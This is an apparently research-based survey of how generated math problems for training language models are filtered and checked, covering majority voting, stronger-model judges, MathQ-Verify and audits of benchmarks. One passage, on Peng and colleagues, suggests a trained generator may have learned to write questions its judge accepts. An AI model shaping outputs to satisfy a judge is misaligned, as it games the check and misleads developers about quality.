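The result depends heavily on the quality of the solver and the generator. In the table, the stronger solver disagrees with the generator on only 5% of valid problems, and the better generator writes only 20 invalid problems:

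| Case | Valid problems marked | Invalid problems marked | Invalid share of marked problems | Invalid share after discarding them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 160 | 160 | 50% | 5.9% |
| Stronger solver | 40 | 160 | 80% | 5.0% |
| Better generator | 196 | 16 | 7.5% | 0.5% |

With the better generator, discarding the marked problems removes 16 invalid problems but also 196 valid ones, which may well not be worth it. That depends on how often generators write invalid problems when they try to write hard ones.

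*Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026) describes a pipeline that looks for concepts on which language models do badly and then has a language model write problems about them. The generator is prone to mistakes on the same concepts, so the team had to remove invalid, incorrect, incomplete and ambiguous problems. The team then derived the answers from three strong models and checked them by agreement between the models and by hand.

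Peng and colleagues observed the trade-off directly. They asked models to make a question harder in up to eight successive rounds and recorded how many of the results were solvable. For smaller models, the solvable share fell sharply as the questions got harder. It stayed high for GLM-4.6, a much larger model, and for an 8-billion-parameter generator that the team had trained to write hard, solvable questions. The generator's result is less convincing because the pipeline used another model, Qwen3-32B, to judge solvability, and the generator's training reward used such judgements. The generator may partly have learned to write questions that this judge accepts.

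The best evidence against a strong link comes from Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MathDuels*, a benchmark in which models write problems for one another. Nineteen leading models wrote 570 problems under instructions to make them difficult, and a verifier based on GPT-5.4 excluded only 11, or 1.9%, as ill-posed. This looks like the better generator in the table. There are reasons for caution, though:

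- The verifier examined a problem only if at least one model had failed it.
- If the author's answer was wrong but the problem was sound, the verifier replaced the answer and kept the problem, so the 11 exclusions do not include wrong reference answers.
- Many of the problems were not very hard for these models. Every model other than the author solved 39% of them, and even the most difficult author's problems had an average solve rate of 62.9%.

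Xu and colleagues also rechecked 414 problems with a verifier based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the two verifiers agreed on whether to keep or exclude 97.5% of them. This figure means little because so few problems were excluded. Two verifiers that each excluded 2% of problems at random would agree about 96% of the time. The actual verifiers disagreed on about ten problems, nearly as many as the benchmark excluded in total.

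### SPARQ: training on the harder, noisier problems

Havrilla and colleagues tested what happens if a pipeline prefers the problems that its solver usually fails. They started from the 7,500 training problems in MATH. Gemma-2-27b-it, an open model from Google, wrote new problems and solutions based on them. A smaller model, Gemma-2-9b, attempted each new problem 16 times after fine-tuning on the original set. If *s* is the pass rate, the quality of the pair is

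$$\text{quality} = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } 0.1 \le s \le 0.9 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The limits are meant to remove trivial problems, impossible ones and some of the pairs with faulty solutions. Within those limits, a problem scores higher the more often attempts to solve it fail, so the quadratic with the wrong answer gets a quality of 0.875, higher than the 0.75 for the valid problem about number bases.

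To find out how often this happens, the team had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, solve about 1,000 of the problems. They labeled a pair valid if Gemini's final answer matched the generator's and invalid otherwise. The share of valid pairs fell steadily as the problems got harder for the solver. Gemini's mistakes on hard problems would produce the same pattern, but they probably explain only a small part of it, because Gemini is far stronger than the solver and the problems resemble those in MATH.

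The team then fine-tuned the solver on sets with different average qualities, drawn from about 150,000 problems with a quality above zero. Each training example paired a problem with one of the solver's own attempts that had reached the generator's answer. In sets of at least 8,192 examples, harder problems gave better results. With 32,768 examples, the solver scored more than 2.5 percentage points higher on MATH after training on a set with an average quality of 0.8 (a pass rate of about 20%) than after training on one with an average quality of 0.2.

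The experiment suggests that the benefit of fine-tuning on harder problems outweighed the harm from their higher share of invalid pairs. Havrilla and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning is robust to noise, but they did not measure the harm itself, which would have required an equally hard set without the invalid pairs. The result also comes from supervised fine-tuning, where a worked attempt may contain useful steps even if its final answer is wrong, and it does not establish how much noise training can tolerate in theory.

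Invalid problems may have done more damage during generation. Some versions of SPARQ used the highest-scoring new problems as seeds for further problems, and these versions did worse than the one that always returned to the original MATH problems. The model scored 44% on MATH after training on data from the most elaborate version, against 47% with the simple version and 38% before training on generated data. Havrilla and colleagues suspect that hard invalid problems got into the pool of seeds and led to more invalid problems.

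The team tested whether the new problems written from a seed could reveal if the seed was valid, since invalid seeds were suspected of leading to worse problems. They generated 16 new problems from each of the 1,000 labeled pairs and compared valid and invalid seeds with pass rates between 0.1 and 0.5. They found no useful difference, and about 28% of the new problems in both groups had a quality of zero. The filter therefore failed, but invalid seeds may still lead to worse problems, because the quality score is itself a poor measure of validity.

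### FLAMES: six ways to filter the same problems

If hard and invalid problems look alike, a stricter filter should lose more useful problems. Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *FLAMES*, compared six filtering strategies on one collection of 150,000 generated problems. A model had written the problems by repeatedly making existing ones more complex, and a smaller mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, had solved each of them three times. The strategies used four basic tools:

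- agreement among the three answers, either by all of them or by a majority of two
- a solvability filter, in which a model reads the problem and says whether it can be solved
- a reward model, which chooses the best-looking solution
- the first solution, taken without any check.

The team fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B on the problems that each strategy kept, and again on equal samples of 45,000. The scores are average accuracies on GSM8K and MATH:

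| Strategy | Problems kept | Score with all kept problems | Score with 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers agree | 45,000 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| Solvability filter, then reward model | 70,000 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| Solvability filter, then first solution | 70,000 | 71.2 | 69.4 |
| At least two answers agree | 90,000 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| First solution, no filter | 150,000 | 73.0 | 69.6 |
| Majority answer if there is one, otherwise first solution | 150,000 | 73.7 | 69.8 |

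The strictest filter gave the worst result, and the two strategies that kept every problem gave the best. The only difference between the bottom row and the majority filter is that the bottom row includes another 60,000 problems, for which all three answers were different. Adding these problems, which are the most likely to be very hard or invalid, raised the score from 72.0 to 73.7.

Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that with a fixed number of generated problems, keeping more of them matters more than having reliable solutions. But on samples of equal size, the scores differ by only 0.7 points, about what chance would produce with tests of this size, so neither strict nor loose filtering had a clear advantage per problem. The strict filters seem to have lost because they left less data, which a developer could make up for by generating more problems if that takes little compute. Filtering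 did help in CoT-Self-Instruct, where the solver learned by GRPO, but that study differed from FLAMES in its models and problems as well as its training method.

The solvability filter was more likely to reject valid problems when they were hard. The team ran it on 500 human-written problems from MATH, all of which have known answers, and it rejected 30% of them, including 14% of the easiest and 49% of the hardest.

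### The audit problem

Seegmiller and colleagues could measure those false rejections only because the MATH problems had an answer key. Generated problems have no labels for validity, so a filter's false acceptances and false rejections on them can't be measured directly. Published error rates instead compare the filter's decisions with those of an auditor, usually a stronger model or a group of human reviewers, so the auditor's mistakes affect the rates. The audit of R-Zero's majority-vote labels, for instance, relied on a stronger model's answers.

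Let *p* be the true share of invalid problems, *c* the share of invalid problems that the auditor catches, and *f* the share of valid problems that the auditor wrongly rejects. The audit then reports an invalid share of

$$r = pc + (1 - p)f$$

In the invented example, 40 of the 680 problems that remain after filtering are invalid, so *p* is 5.9%. Suppose the auditor catches half of the 40 (*c* = 0.5) and wrongly rejects 5% of the 640 valid problems (*f* = 0.05). It will report 52 invalid problems, or 7.6% (*r* = 0.076). That is close to the true rate, but 32 of the 52 are valid, and the auditor has missed 20 invalid problems. The developer could correct the estimate with $p = (r - f)/(c - f)$ if *c* and *f* were known, but measuring them also requires problems with ground-truth labels. Human-written problems can provide rough values, as in FLAMES, although an auditor may do better or worse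 on the flaws in generated problems.

Auditors disagree in practice about how many problems are broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. AI agents under human supervision found 27.4% of the 731 tasks broken, while experienced engineers found 34.1%. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had already flagged, so neither would have found flaws that the filter missed. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after the audit. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes the error rate of SWE-bench Verified as relatively low, but OpenAI's reviewers found flaws in at least 16% of its tasks.

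The results for Humanity's Last Exam vary even more. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Zhai and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions in every subject, using outside experts, repeated attempts by models and a final decision by their own specialists. They accepted 668 questions as released and repaired 1,143. Even after this review, the remaining 689, more than a quarter of the benchmark, stayed undecided because the experts disagreed or because a decision would have needed knowledge or references that the reviewers didn't have. The two audits covered different questions and applied different standards, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

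An audit's design can also exclude hard problems. One check in *Synthesis by Design* (2025) treats a generated question as correct if Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o gives the listed answer. This excludes any valid question that both models get wrong, and it accepts a wrong answer if one of them makes the same mistake as the generator. The study also had people examine 30 questions from each of its two datasets. Samples this small can easily miss less common faults. Even if reviewers found no faults in 30 questions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%.

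Human reviewers in the CoDiQ study found that filtering had kept some invalid questions and removed some valid ones. Three experts with doctorates examined 200 accepted and rejected questions, and judged 82% of the accepted ones valid and 90% of the rejected ones invalid. The model that checked solvability had labeled the valid rejected questions unsolvable because they were too hard for it. Peng and colleagues call this the verifier paradox.

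False acceptances can be far more common when nobody knows the answers in advance. *UQ* (2025) tested models on questions that people had asked but nobody had yet answered. Answers to 144 of the questions passed an automatic validator. Human experts could check 91 of these and found only 10 correct. The validator often missed references to works that do not exist.

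## Agreement among sampled solutions as a substitute for an answer key

One substitute for an answer key is to have a model solve each problem several times and compare its final answers. This requires no human labels, and many pipelines for generated problems use some version of it. Agreement is good evidence of a correct answer under certain conditions, but hard problems and faulty ones often don't meet them.

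### Majority vote, agreement rate and retention threshold

Suppose a model makes *n* attempts at a problem, and *c*(*a*) of them end in the answer *a*. Majority vote takes the answer $\hat{a}$ with the most votes. The agreement rate *s* is the share of attempts that give this answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a c(a), \qquad s = \frac{c(\hat{a})}{n}$$

Majority vote picks the most common answer, even if fewer than half of the attempts gave it. Suppose 16 attempts at counting the perfect-square divisors of 10! give 30 seven times, 60 five times and four other answers once each. The majority answer is 30, and the agreement rate is 7/16, or about 44%. The program that counts the votes has to treat equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer, or it will split the vote between them.

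A pipeline can use the majority answer as a pseudo-label and the agreement rate to decide which problems to keep. The retention threshold is the lowest agreement rate at which a problem stays in the dataset. With a threshold of 50%, the pipeline would discard the divisor problem even though the majority answer is correct. Researchers often call this kind of filtering self-consistency.

### Why agreement might indicate a correct answer

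The argument has three premises:

1. The problem has exactly one answer.
2. The correct answer is the one that the solver is most likely to give.
3. Wrong answers scatter, so no single mistake attracts many votes.

Scatter among wrong answers matters most on hard problems, because it lets the correct answer get the most votes even if the solver is usually wrong. If a solver has a 40% chance of answering correctly and at most a 10% chance of giving any particular wrong answer, the correct answer will usually get the most votes. If it has a 35% chance of answering correctly but a 40% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, that wrong answer will usually win. The solver's chances of answering correctly are similar in the two cases, and a developer can't measure either without an answer key.

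The table gives the chance that the majority answer is correct, with ties broken at random. In the middle column, six wrong answers each have a 10% probability. In the right-hand column, the remaining 25% of attempts give answers that never repeat.

| Attempts | 40% correct, no wrong answer above 10% | 35% correct, one wrong answer at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 16 | 88% | 41% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 32% |
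| 256 | almost 100% | 18% |
| 1,024 | almost 100% | 3% |

In the right-hand column, a small vote helps slightly because it eliminates the scattered answers. After that, more attempts only make the popular mistake more certain to win. If a solver gives one answer with probability *p* and another with a smaller probability *q*, the chance that the less likely answer gets at least as many votes is at most

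$$e^{-n(p-q)^2/2}$$

Correctness doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts find the solver's most likely answer, and whether that answer is correct depends on the solver.

A retention threshold doesn't separate these two problems either. The leading answer has a probability of 40% in both, so a 50% threshold discards both when there are many attempts. With 16 attempts, either problem can pass by chance. The pipeline would keep the first about 28% of the time, almost always with the correct label. It would keep the second about 44% of the time, because two different answers have a fair chance of reaching eight votes, and the label would be wrong in nearly two-thirds of those cases.

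### Problems with several answers or none

Agreement can be high even if a problem is ill-posed. Without the words "beginning with 1", the erased-number problem has four possible answers, one of which is 7. Suppose a solver has memorized the 1982 version and doesn't notice the missing words. It might answer 7 in 14 of 16 attempts, an agreement rate of 88%, and the problem would pass any ordinary threshold.

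If the attempts had instead assumed different starting numbers, the votes would have split and the threshold would probably have removed the problem. Voting therefore detects a missing condition only if the solver makes different assumptions across attempts. Generated problems often imitate well-known ones, which makes a solver more likely to make the same assumption every time.

### Wrong answers that coincide

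The answer format limits how many different wrong answers the sampled solutions can give. On a yes-or-no question, all wrong solutions give the same answer. The most common answer always has at least half of the votes, so a 50% threshold never discards anything. A question with four options has only three possible wrong answers. The prompt that Yu and colleagues give their generator allows both kinds of question, as well as questions with numerical answers.

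Sampled solutions have more room to disagree when the answer is a number, but some mistakes are easy to repeat. *SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an attempt to compute 99² + 99 + 1 in which the model rewrote the sum as (99 + 1)² and answered 10,000 instead of 9,901. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) includes another mistaken attempt, for the generated problem 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver calculated that the division gives about 3.69, kept only the whole number 3, and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. A single attempt doesn't show what the other samples answered, but a solver that habitually drops fractions would agree with itself on 235.

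### How often the majority is wrong

Researchers can use problems with known answers to measure how often the majority answer is wrong. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, did this for models that train on unlabeled test questions, with the majority answer as the pseudo-label. Majority answers were wrong much more often on harder problems. The majority answer from 16 attempts by a small mathematical model was right on 65.0% of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, 49.4% of problems from the AMC, the contest that leads to the AIME, and 19.2% of problems from the 2024 AIME.

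Video questions can be at least as difficult to label by vote as contest mathematics. Zhu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Tempo-Zero*, describe a system in which programs produce simple animated videos, such as a shell game. The program that moves the objects also records what happened, so the correct answer to each question is known without a vote. A model made eight attempts at each question, and the team compared the majority with the program's answer in 7,420 such groups. The majority was wrong in 52.5% of them:

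- In 26.3% of all groups, at least one attempt was correct but lost the vote.
- In 14.8%, all eight attempts agreed on the same wrong option.
- In the remaining 11.4%, no attempt was correct, but the attempts disagreed.

Even requiring unanimous agreement would have kept many wrong labels. Solutions were unanimous in 62.3% of groups, but the majority answer was right in only 47.5% of all groups. Even if every group with a right majority was unanimous, the remaining 14.8% of groups were unanimous and wrong, so at least 24% of unanimous groups had wrong labels.

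| Problems | Model that voted | Majority wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 14.6% | Liang and colleagues |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 35.0% | Liao and colleagues |
| AMC | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.6% | Liao and colleagues |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 80.8% | Liao and colleagues |
| Video questions | Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.2% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Video questions | Qwen3-VL-4B | 56.8% | Zhu and colleagues |

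The video questions probably went so badly for several reasons. Most of the questions offer only a few options, so wrong answers can easily coincide. All eight attempts also use the same sampled frames, so if the model misperceives which cup hides the ball, it may do so every time. The models were also weak at the task. Before training, the larger one scored 25.9% on a held-out set, about what guessing among four options would give. The system also deliberately favors questions near the limit of the solver's ability. The 52.5% is therefore a warning about hard, multiple-choice material and should not be read as an estimate for generated problems in general.

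Stronger models make fewer mistakes on any fixed set of problems, as the two MATH-500 rows suggest. But a pipeline that always selects problems at the edge of its solver's ability will keep choosing ones where the majority answer is unreliable. The harm can also grow if the model trains on its own majority labels for many rounds, since each round makes it more likely to repeat the wrong answers that won the vote.

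### A 50% threshold and a second model

Liang and colleagues require a minimum level of agreement among sampled answers and also test problems on the model in training. Their system first trains a model on existing problems and records which ones the model fails to learn. Another model then writes a million new problems that use the same concepts. Language models rate each new problem for quality, and this step, by far the strictest, discards 78.35% of them. A strong reasoning model, the teacher, then answers each remaining problem several times, and the system keeps a problem only if at least half of the answers agree. Finally, the model in training, the student, attempts each problem, and the system keeps those where between 25% and 75% of the student's attempts match the teacher's majority answer.

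To measure how reliable such labels are, the team treated MATH-500 as if it were generated data, with a teacher that was generally weaker than the student:

| Rule | Problems kept | Teacher's answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 500 | 80.6% |
| Majority answer | 500 | 85.4% |
| Majority answer with more than 50% agreement | 444 | 94.4% |
| The same, and at least 25% of the student's attempts match | 407 | 97.5% |

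The threshold discarded 56 problems, or 11.2%, and the percentages imply that the majority was wrong on about 48 of them and right on only eight. The student's check was less selective, removing about 15 more wrong labels but also about 22 correct ones. About ten wrong labels survived both checks.

MATH-500 is a favorable test, however, because its problems were written by humans and have known answers, so almost all of them are well-posed. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the checks handle faulty problems. Agreement was also less reliable in some subjects. In geometry, the majority answer was right on 67.8% of all problems and on 94.9% of those that passed both checks.

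Two generated problems that the team prints show why the student's check is useful. In one, the solver must find the length *AD* in a triangle where *D* is the midpoint of *BC* and *BD* is 3 more than *DC*. A midpoint makes those two lengths equal, so the conditions contradict each other, but the problem has a reference answer of 15/2. None of the student's attempts matched it. In the other, a line through a triangle's incenter *I*, the center of the circle that touches all three sides, must be tangent to that circle, which is impossible for a line through its center. Liang and colleagues label this problem "hard" rather than unsolvable, and 6.25% of the student's attempts matched its reference answer of 2. Both match rates are below the 25% minimum.

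Together, the two checks catch scattered answers and mistakes that only the teacher makes. They miss mistakes that both models often make, and they discard valid problems that the student rarely solves. The second model is also much less useful if it isn't separate from the first. When one 14-billion-parameter model wrote, rated and answered its own problems, it rated them higher than the models in the standard pipeline rated theirs. Training on these problems raised its average score by only 1.2 points, compared with 7.7 points for a 32-billion-parameter model in the standard pipeline, although the two experiments also differ in model size.

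### Comparing the vote with the generator's answer

A generator can supply an answer along with its problem, but researchers disagree about how much to trust that answer. Chen and colleagues see no reason to trust the generator's answer over the solver's, because the two share the same weights. For arithmetic and algebra, their generator therefore writes only a question. The solver makes four attempts and, as in R-Zero, every attempt that matches the majority answer earns a reward.

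This simple design raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. But rewarding the model only for correct formatting raised the scores to 82.6% and 55.3%, so most of the gain on linear equations didn't require a vote. The scores are also somewhat optimistic because they are the best that each run reached on the test set during training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the system has no way to correct mistakes the solver makes consistently.

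Yu and colleagues argue that the generator's answer carries extra information because their generator reasons step by step while it constructs the problem. Their check requires the majority of fresh attempts to match this answer, which is stricter than a 50% threshold. It kept 2,926 of 5,000 pairs, while the threshold kept 4,034, and training on the smaller set gave a higher average test score (57.2% against 55.1%). With 893 pairs in each set, the score was 54.2% for their check and either 53.1% or 52.7% for the threshold, because two tables in the paper give different figures. This advantage of 1.1 or 1.5 points is modest, particularly as two of the four tests have only 30 and 40 questions.

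Whether to trust the generator's answer seems to depend on how the generator produced it. In another version, the generator wrote its questions and answers without step-by-step reasoning, and only 646 of its 5,000 pairs passed the same test. Both arguments can therefore be right, because two answers from the same weights may not be equally reliable if only one was produced with step-by-step reasoning.

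The experiments also suggest that voting is more useful for choosing problems than for correcting labels. When the generator wrote questions without answers, training on labels from single attempts gave an average score of 53.4%, and training on majority answers gave 53.6%. Removing the problems with less than 50% agreement raised these scores to 55.5% and 54.5%.

Comparing the vote with the generator's answer catches mistakes that fresh attempts don't repeat, but it misses mistakes that the generator and solver share. In the polynomial problem from Havrilla and colleagues, nine of 16 attempts matched the generator's wrong answer, so the problem and its answer would pass both this test and a 50% threshold. In their number-base problem, which was valid, only four attempts matched the generator's correct answer. The threshold would discard this problem unless at least eight attempts agreed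 on another answer, in which case the pipeline would keep it with a wrong label.

### Solving the problem again in a new context

A generator may understand its own question only because it knows what it meant to ask. Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, published in October 2026, try to detect this by having the generator answer the question again under different conditions. The procedure has four steps:

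1. The generator receives only a topic, such as abstract algebra, and writes a question, a line of reasoning and an answer.
2. It solves the question in a fresh context, without its earlier reasoning, and must reach the same answer.
3. It rewords the question without changing the meaning, solves the new version, and must reach the same answer again.
4. The model in training attempts the question several times. If every attempt matches the generator's answer, the system discards the question as too easy.

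In the second and third steps, answers must agree across different contexts and wordings instead of across many samples of the same prompt. This catches questions whose answers depend on something the generator left unstated. Rewording can also expose an ambiguous term. For example, if "natural numbers" becomes "positive whole numbers", the number of them below 10 may change from 10 to 9 because 0 is no longer counted.

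The model then trains using the answer it generated. A slowly updated copy of the model receives the question, reasoning and answer, while the model in training receives only the question and learns to match the copy's predictions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, a small Gemma 4 model scored 37.5% before training. It scored 42.7% after training on unfiltered questions, 45.4% after filtering with the two repeat solutions, and 47.7% when the system also removed the easy questions. The 47.7% score had a standard deviation of 0.8 points over three runs, so the improvements are probably not due to chance.

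The repeat solutions raised the score by 2.7 points, but more accurate answers may not be the main reason. With all the filters off, the team replaced 75% of the generated answers with wrong ones, and the score fell by only 1.9 points. The repeat solutions may have helped partly by removing ambiguous or broken questions, which remain a problem however good the hint is.

Sick and colleagues concede that their check measures consistency, not correctness. A model with a false belief will usually give the same wrong answer in a fresh context and under a new wording. It would also repeat the memorized answer of 7, because a faithful rewording of the erased-number problem would still resemble the original and still lack the starting number. Some agreement is also luck, since on four-option questions a model that guessed at random each time would match its first answer twice in a row one time in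 16.

Removing the easy questions has a cost as well, because a larger share of the remaining questions probably have wrong labels.

### Giving checked attempts more votes

All of these methods compare a model's answers with other answers from language models. Liao and colleagues add evidence from outside the models by running code. A second model, the verifier, translates each attempt's reasoning into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the attempt's final answer, the attempt counts as verified and gets extra votes. They found that five votes worked best for the small mathematical model.

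Suppose 16 attempts at the divisor problem give 60 eight times, 30 five times and three other answers once each, so 60 would win an ordinary vote. Now suppose the code confirms one of the attempts that gave 60 and three of those that gave 30. If each confirmed attempt counts as five votes, 60, which is wrong, gets 7 + 5 = 12 votes and 30, which is correct, gets 2 + 15 = 17, so the label changes to 30.

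Training with these weighted votes worked better than ordinary majority voting in all 15 comparisons, across five models and three mathematics benchmarks. The small model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. When the same model checked its own attempts, it reached only 16.7%, so in this case much of the gain depended on the separate verifier.

The labels improved less than the training results suggest. The extra votes for verified attempts changed the majority answer on 5.40% of AIME questions, 10.75% of AMC questions and 12.87% of MATH-500 questions, and not every change was a correction. For the small model without further training, checking 16 attempts per question with code raised the share of correct majority answers from 19.2% to 20.8% on the AIME, from 49.4% to 51.5% on the AMC and from 65.0% to 65.5% on MATH-500. The verifier judged that model's attempts correctly only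 73.2% of the time. This also explains why extra votes worked better than counting only verified attempts, which would discard every correct attempt that the verifier failed to confirm.

Running code is good at catching slips in calculation but less help with a wrong approach, because the program follows the reasoning of the attempt it is supposed to check. If a model wrongly rewrites 99² + 99 + 1 as (99 + 1)², a program that evaluates the original expression returns 9,901 and exposes the error, but one that evaluates the rewritten expression returns 10,000, which matches the model's wrong answer. Similarly, in the erased-number problem, a program written on the assumption that the numbers start at 1 would confirm 7.

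The benefit was much larger on knights-and-knaves puzzles, which a computer can check more completely. The solver has to work out whether each of two characters is a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. There are only four possible answers, so wrong attempts can easily agree. Training on ordinary majority votes lowered a model's accuracy from 52.13% to 48.58%, while training on weighted votes raised it to 78.50%. For the weighted version, the verifier translated solutions into logical constraints, and a program called Z3 tested whether the constraints could all be true at once.

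## A stronger model as judge or answer key

If a solver makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, more attempts won't expose the mistake. Many pipelines therefore use an oracle, a checker that the developer trusts more than the generator and solver. An oracle can also be wrong, and how far to trust it depends on its advantage over the models it checks.

### What gives an oracle its advantage

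The most obvious advantage of using a stronger model is its greater capability. Havrilla and colleagues, for example, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label problems meant for a much weaker model. Developers training the strongest available model can't do this because they have no stronger model to use.

An oracle can also have more information than the solver. An oracle that is given the document a question is based on can read the answer there, while the solver has to remember it or search for it. Or the oracle can use more computation, by reasoning for longer, making more attempts or judging the same answer several times.

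A narrower task can also help. Asking a model whether two conditions conflict lets it look for one kind of fault, instead of every kind at once as it must when asked whether a problem is good. The last three advantages don't require a stronger model, so the same model can serve as both solver and oracle if it works under better conditions as the oracle.

### Solving again, judging the pair, inspecting the question

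A stronger model can solve each problem without access to the generator's answer, and the pipeline keeps the problem and its answer only if the two models' answers match. This catches a wrong answer from the generator unless the stronger model gives the same wrong answer. It also discards valid problem-answer pairs when the stronger model fails to solve the problem.

The stronger model can also judge a finished question-answer pair. *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) does this for factual questions based on Wikipedia. Two large models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B, first apply three pass-or-fail tests: the question must not give away the answer, the answer must be objective and verifiable, and the answer must be correct. The judges then award up to 12 points for qualities such as educational value, specificity and logic.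 The system discards a pair that scores zero on any quality or averages less than 8 points.

A small model trained on the filtered pairs averaged 22.8% on six tests of factual knowledge, compared with 21.7% without the filter. The benefit was small, perhaps partly because one of the two judges, DeepSeek V3.2, also wrote the questions.

The third use is to inspect the question before any attempt to answer it. This can prevent many wasted attempts at a broken problem. It also avoids showing the judge a plausible solution, which might make a faulty question look sound. The inspection can't detect a wrong reference answer.

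### MathQ-Verify's five steps

MathQ-Verify, which Shen and colleagues built alongside the ValiMath benchmark, checks only the questions. A language model first splits each question into its smallest separate conditions and its goals, the quantities to find. The model then answers a series of narrow questions about these parts, and the procedure rejects the problem as soon as one check fails.

An invented question with a fault for every step shows what each one does:

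> Rewrite this problem. A rectangel has whole-number sides in centimetres, an area of −24 cm² and a perimeter of 21 cm. How long is its longer side?

1. **Instructions.** "Rewrite this problem" is an instruction to a writer and has no place in a mathematics question. Suppose an editor deletes it.
2. **Language.** The editor corrects "rectangel".
3. **Single conditions.** No rectangle has a negative area, so this condition is wrong whatever the others say. The editor changes it to 24 cm².
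4. **Conflicts between conditions.** A rectangle with whole-number sides has an even perimeter, so it can't have a perimeter of 21 cm. Each condition is reasonable by itself, and the conflict appears only when the model considers them together. The editor deletes the perimeter.
5. **Completeness.** The sides could now be 1 and 24, 2 and 12, 3 and 8, or 4 and 6, so the longer side has four possible lengths. Adding a perimeter of 20 cm leaves only 4 and 6, and the answer is 6 cm.

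The fourth repair created the fifth fault, so a pipeline that repairs questions should run all the steps again afterwards. Shen and colleagues define the steps in terms of formal logic, but a prompted language model carries them out, so the procedure can overlook a contradiction or report one that doesn't exist.

### Five narrow questions against one broad one

Shen and colleagues compared the procedure with direct judging, in which the same model simply labels a question correct or incorrect. Precision is the share of accepted questions that are sound, and recall is the share of sound questions that the judge accepts. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. In the table, the number before each arrow is for direct judging and the number after it is for the five-step procedure. The recall figures are calculated from the published precision and F1.

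| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.0% → 86.7% | 68.8% → 68.9% | 73.1% → 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2% → 85.1% | 73.0% → 73.1% | 75.5% → 78.6% |
| o4-mini | 78.9% → 80.9% | 76.4% → 86.0% | 77.6% → 83.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% → 76.1% | 70.1% → 79.0% | 71.7% → 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.3% → 66.4% | 75.9% → 69.2% | 71.9% → 67.8% |
| No judge (accept everything) | 60.5% | 100% | 75.4% |

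F1 is a poor guide here. Because 60.5% of the questions in ValiMath are sound, accepting all of them gives a higher F1 than direct judging by DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o, as the last row shows. Precision matters more to a developer who can easily generate replacements for the sound questions that a judge discards. The five steps raised precision for every judge in the table except Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model that often failed to follow the instructions.

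Precision also depends on the share of questions that are flawed. DeepSeek-R1 with the five steps accepted 16% of the flawed questions and 69% of the sound ones. If 30% of a generator's questions were flawed and R1 accepted questions at the same rates, about 9% of the accepted questions would be flawed, and R1 would have rejected nearly a third of the sound ones.

Much of the improvement may come from catching surface faults such as misspellings. When the team removed one step at a time with o4-mini as the judge, dropping the language check lowered precision by 6.4 points, to 74.5%, which is worse than direct judging. Dropping the check for conflicts lowered it by only 2.0 points, and dropping the completeness check by 1.4. Many misspelt questions still have exactly one answer, so a pipeline that only needs well-posed problems would gain less from the procedure than the headline improvement.

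### Voting among judges

A panel of judges can be stricter than any one of them. Shen and colleagues counted how many questions passed under different voting rules, with every judge using the five steps:

| Rule | Flawed questions accepted (of 848) | Sound questions accepted (of 1,299) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts | 208 | 1,029 | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 accepts | 137 | 895 | 86.7% |
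| Both accept | 95 | 815 | 89.6% |
| Five models all accept | 54 | 660 | 92.4% |

Using five judges instead of one removed 83 more flawed questions and 235 more sound ones. That may be a good trade if new questions are easy to generate, but using five judges also multiplies the computation needed for checking. Shen and colleagues recommend the rule with two judges.

### MathDebugger: judging questions and answers separately

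*MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), a larger test by some of the same researchers, also covers answers. Half of its 4,000 machine-written questions are flawed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge of the easier questions, with 76.3% accuracy, and o1 was the best judge of the harder ones, with 76.4%. All the models tested came out in 2024 or 2025, and today's leading models may well do better.

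The benchmark also has 2,000 answers to sound questions, 610 of them wrong. The best judge's accuracy of 82.4% on the easier set is weak evidence that these answers are easier to judge, because accepting every answer in that set would score 79.6%, only 2.8 points lower. On the harder set, the best judge scored 78.6%, which is 15.8 points above the 62.8% from accepting every answer.

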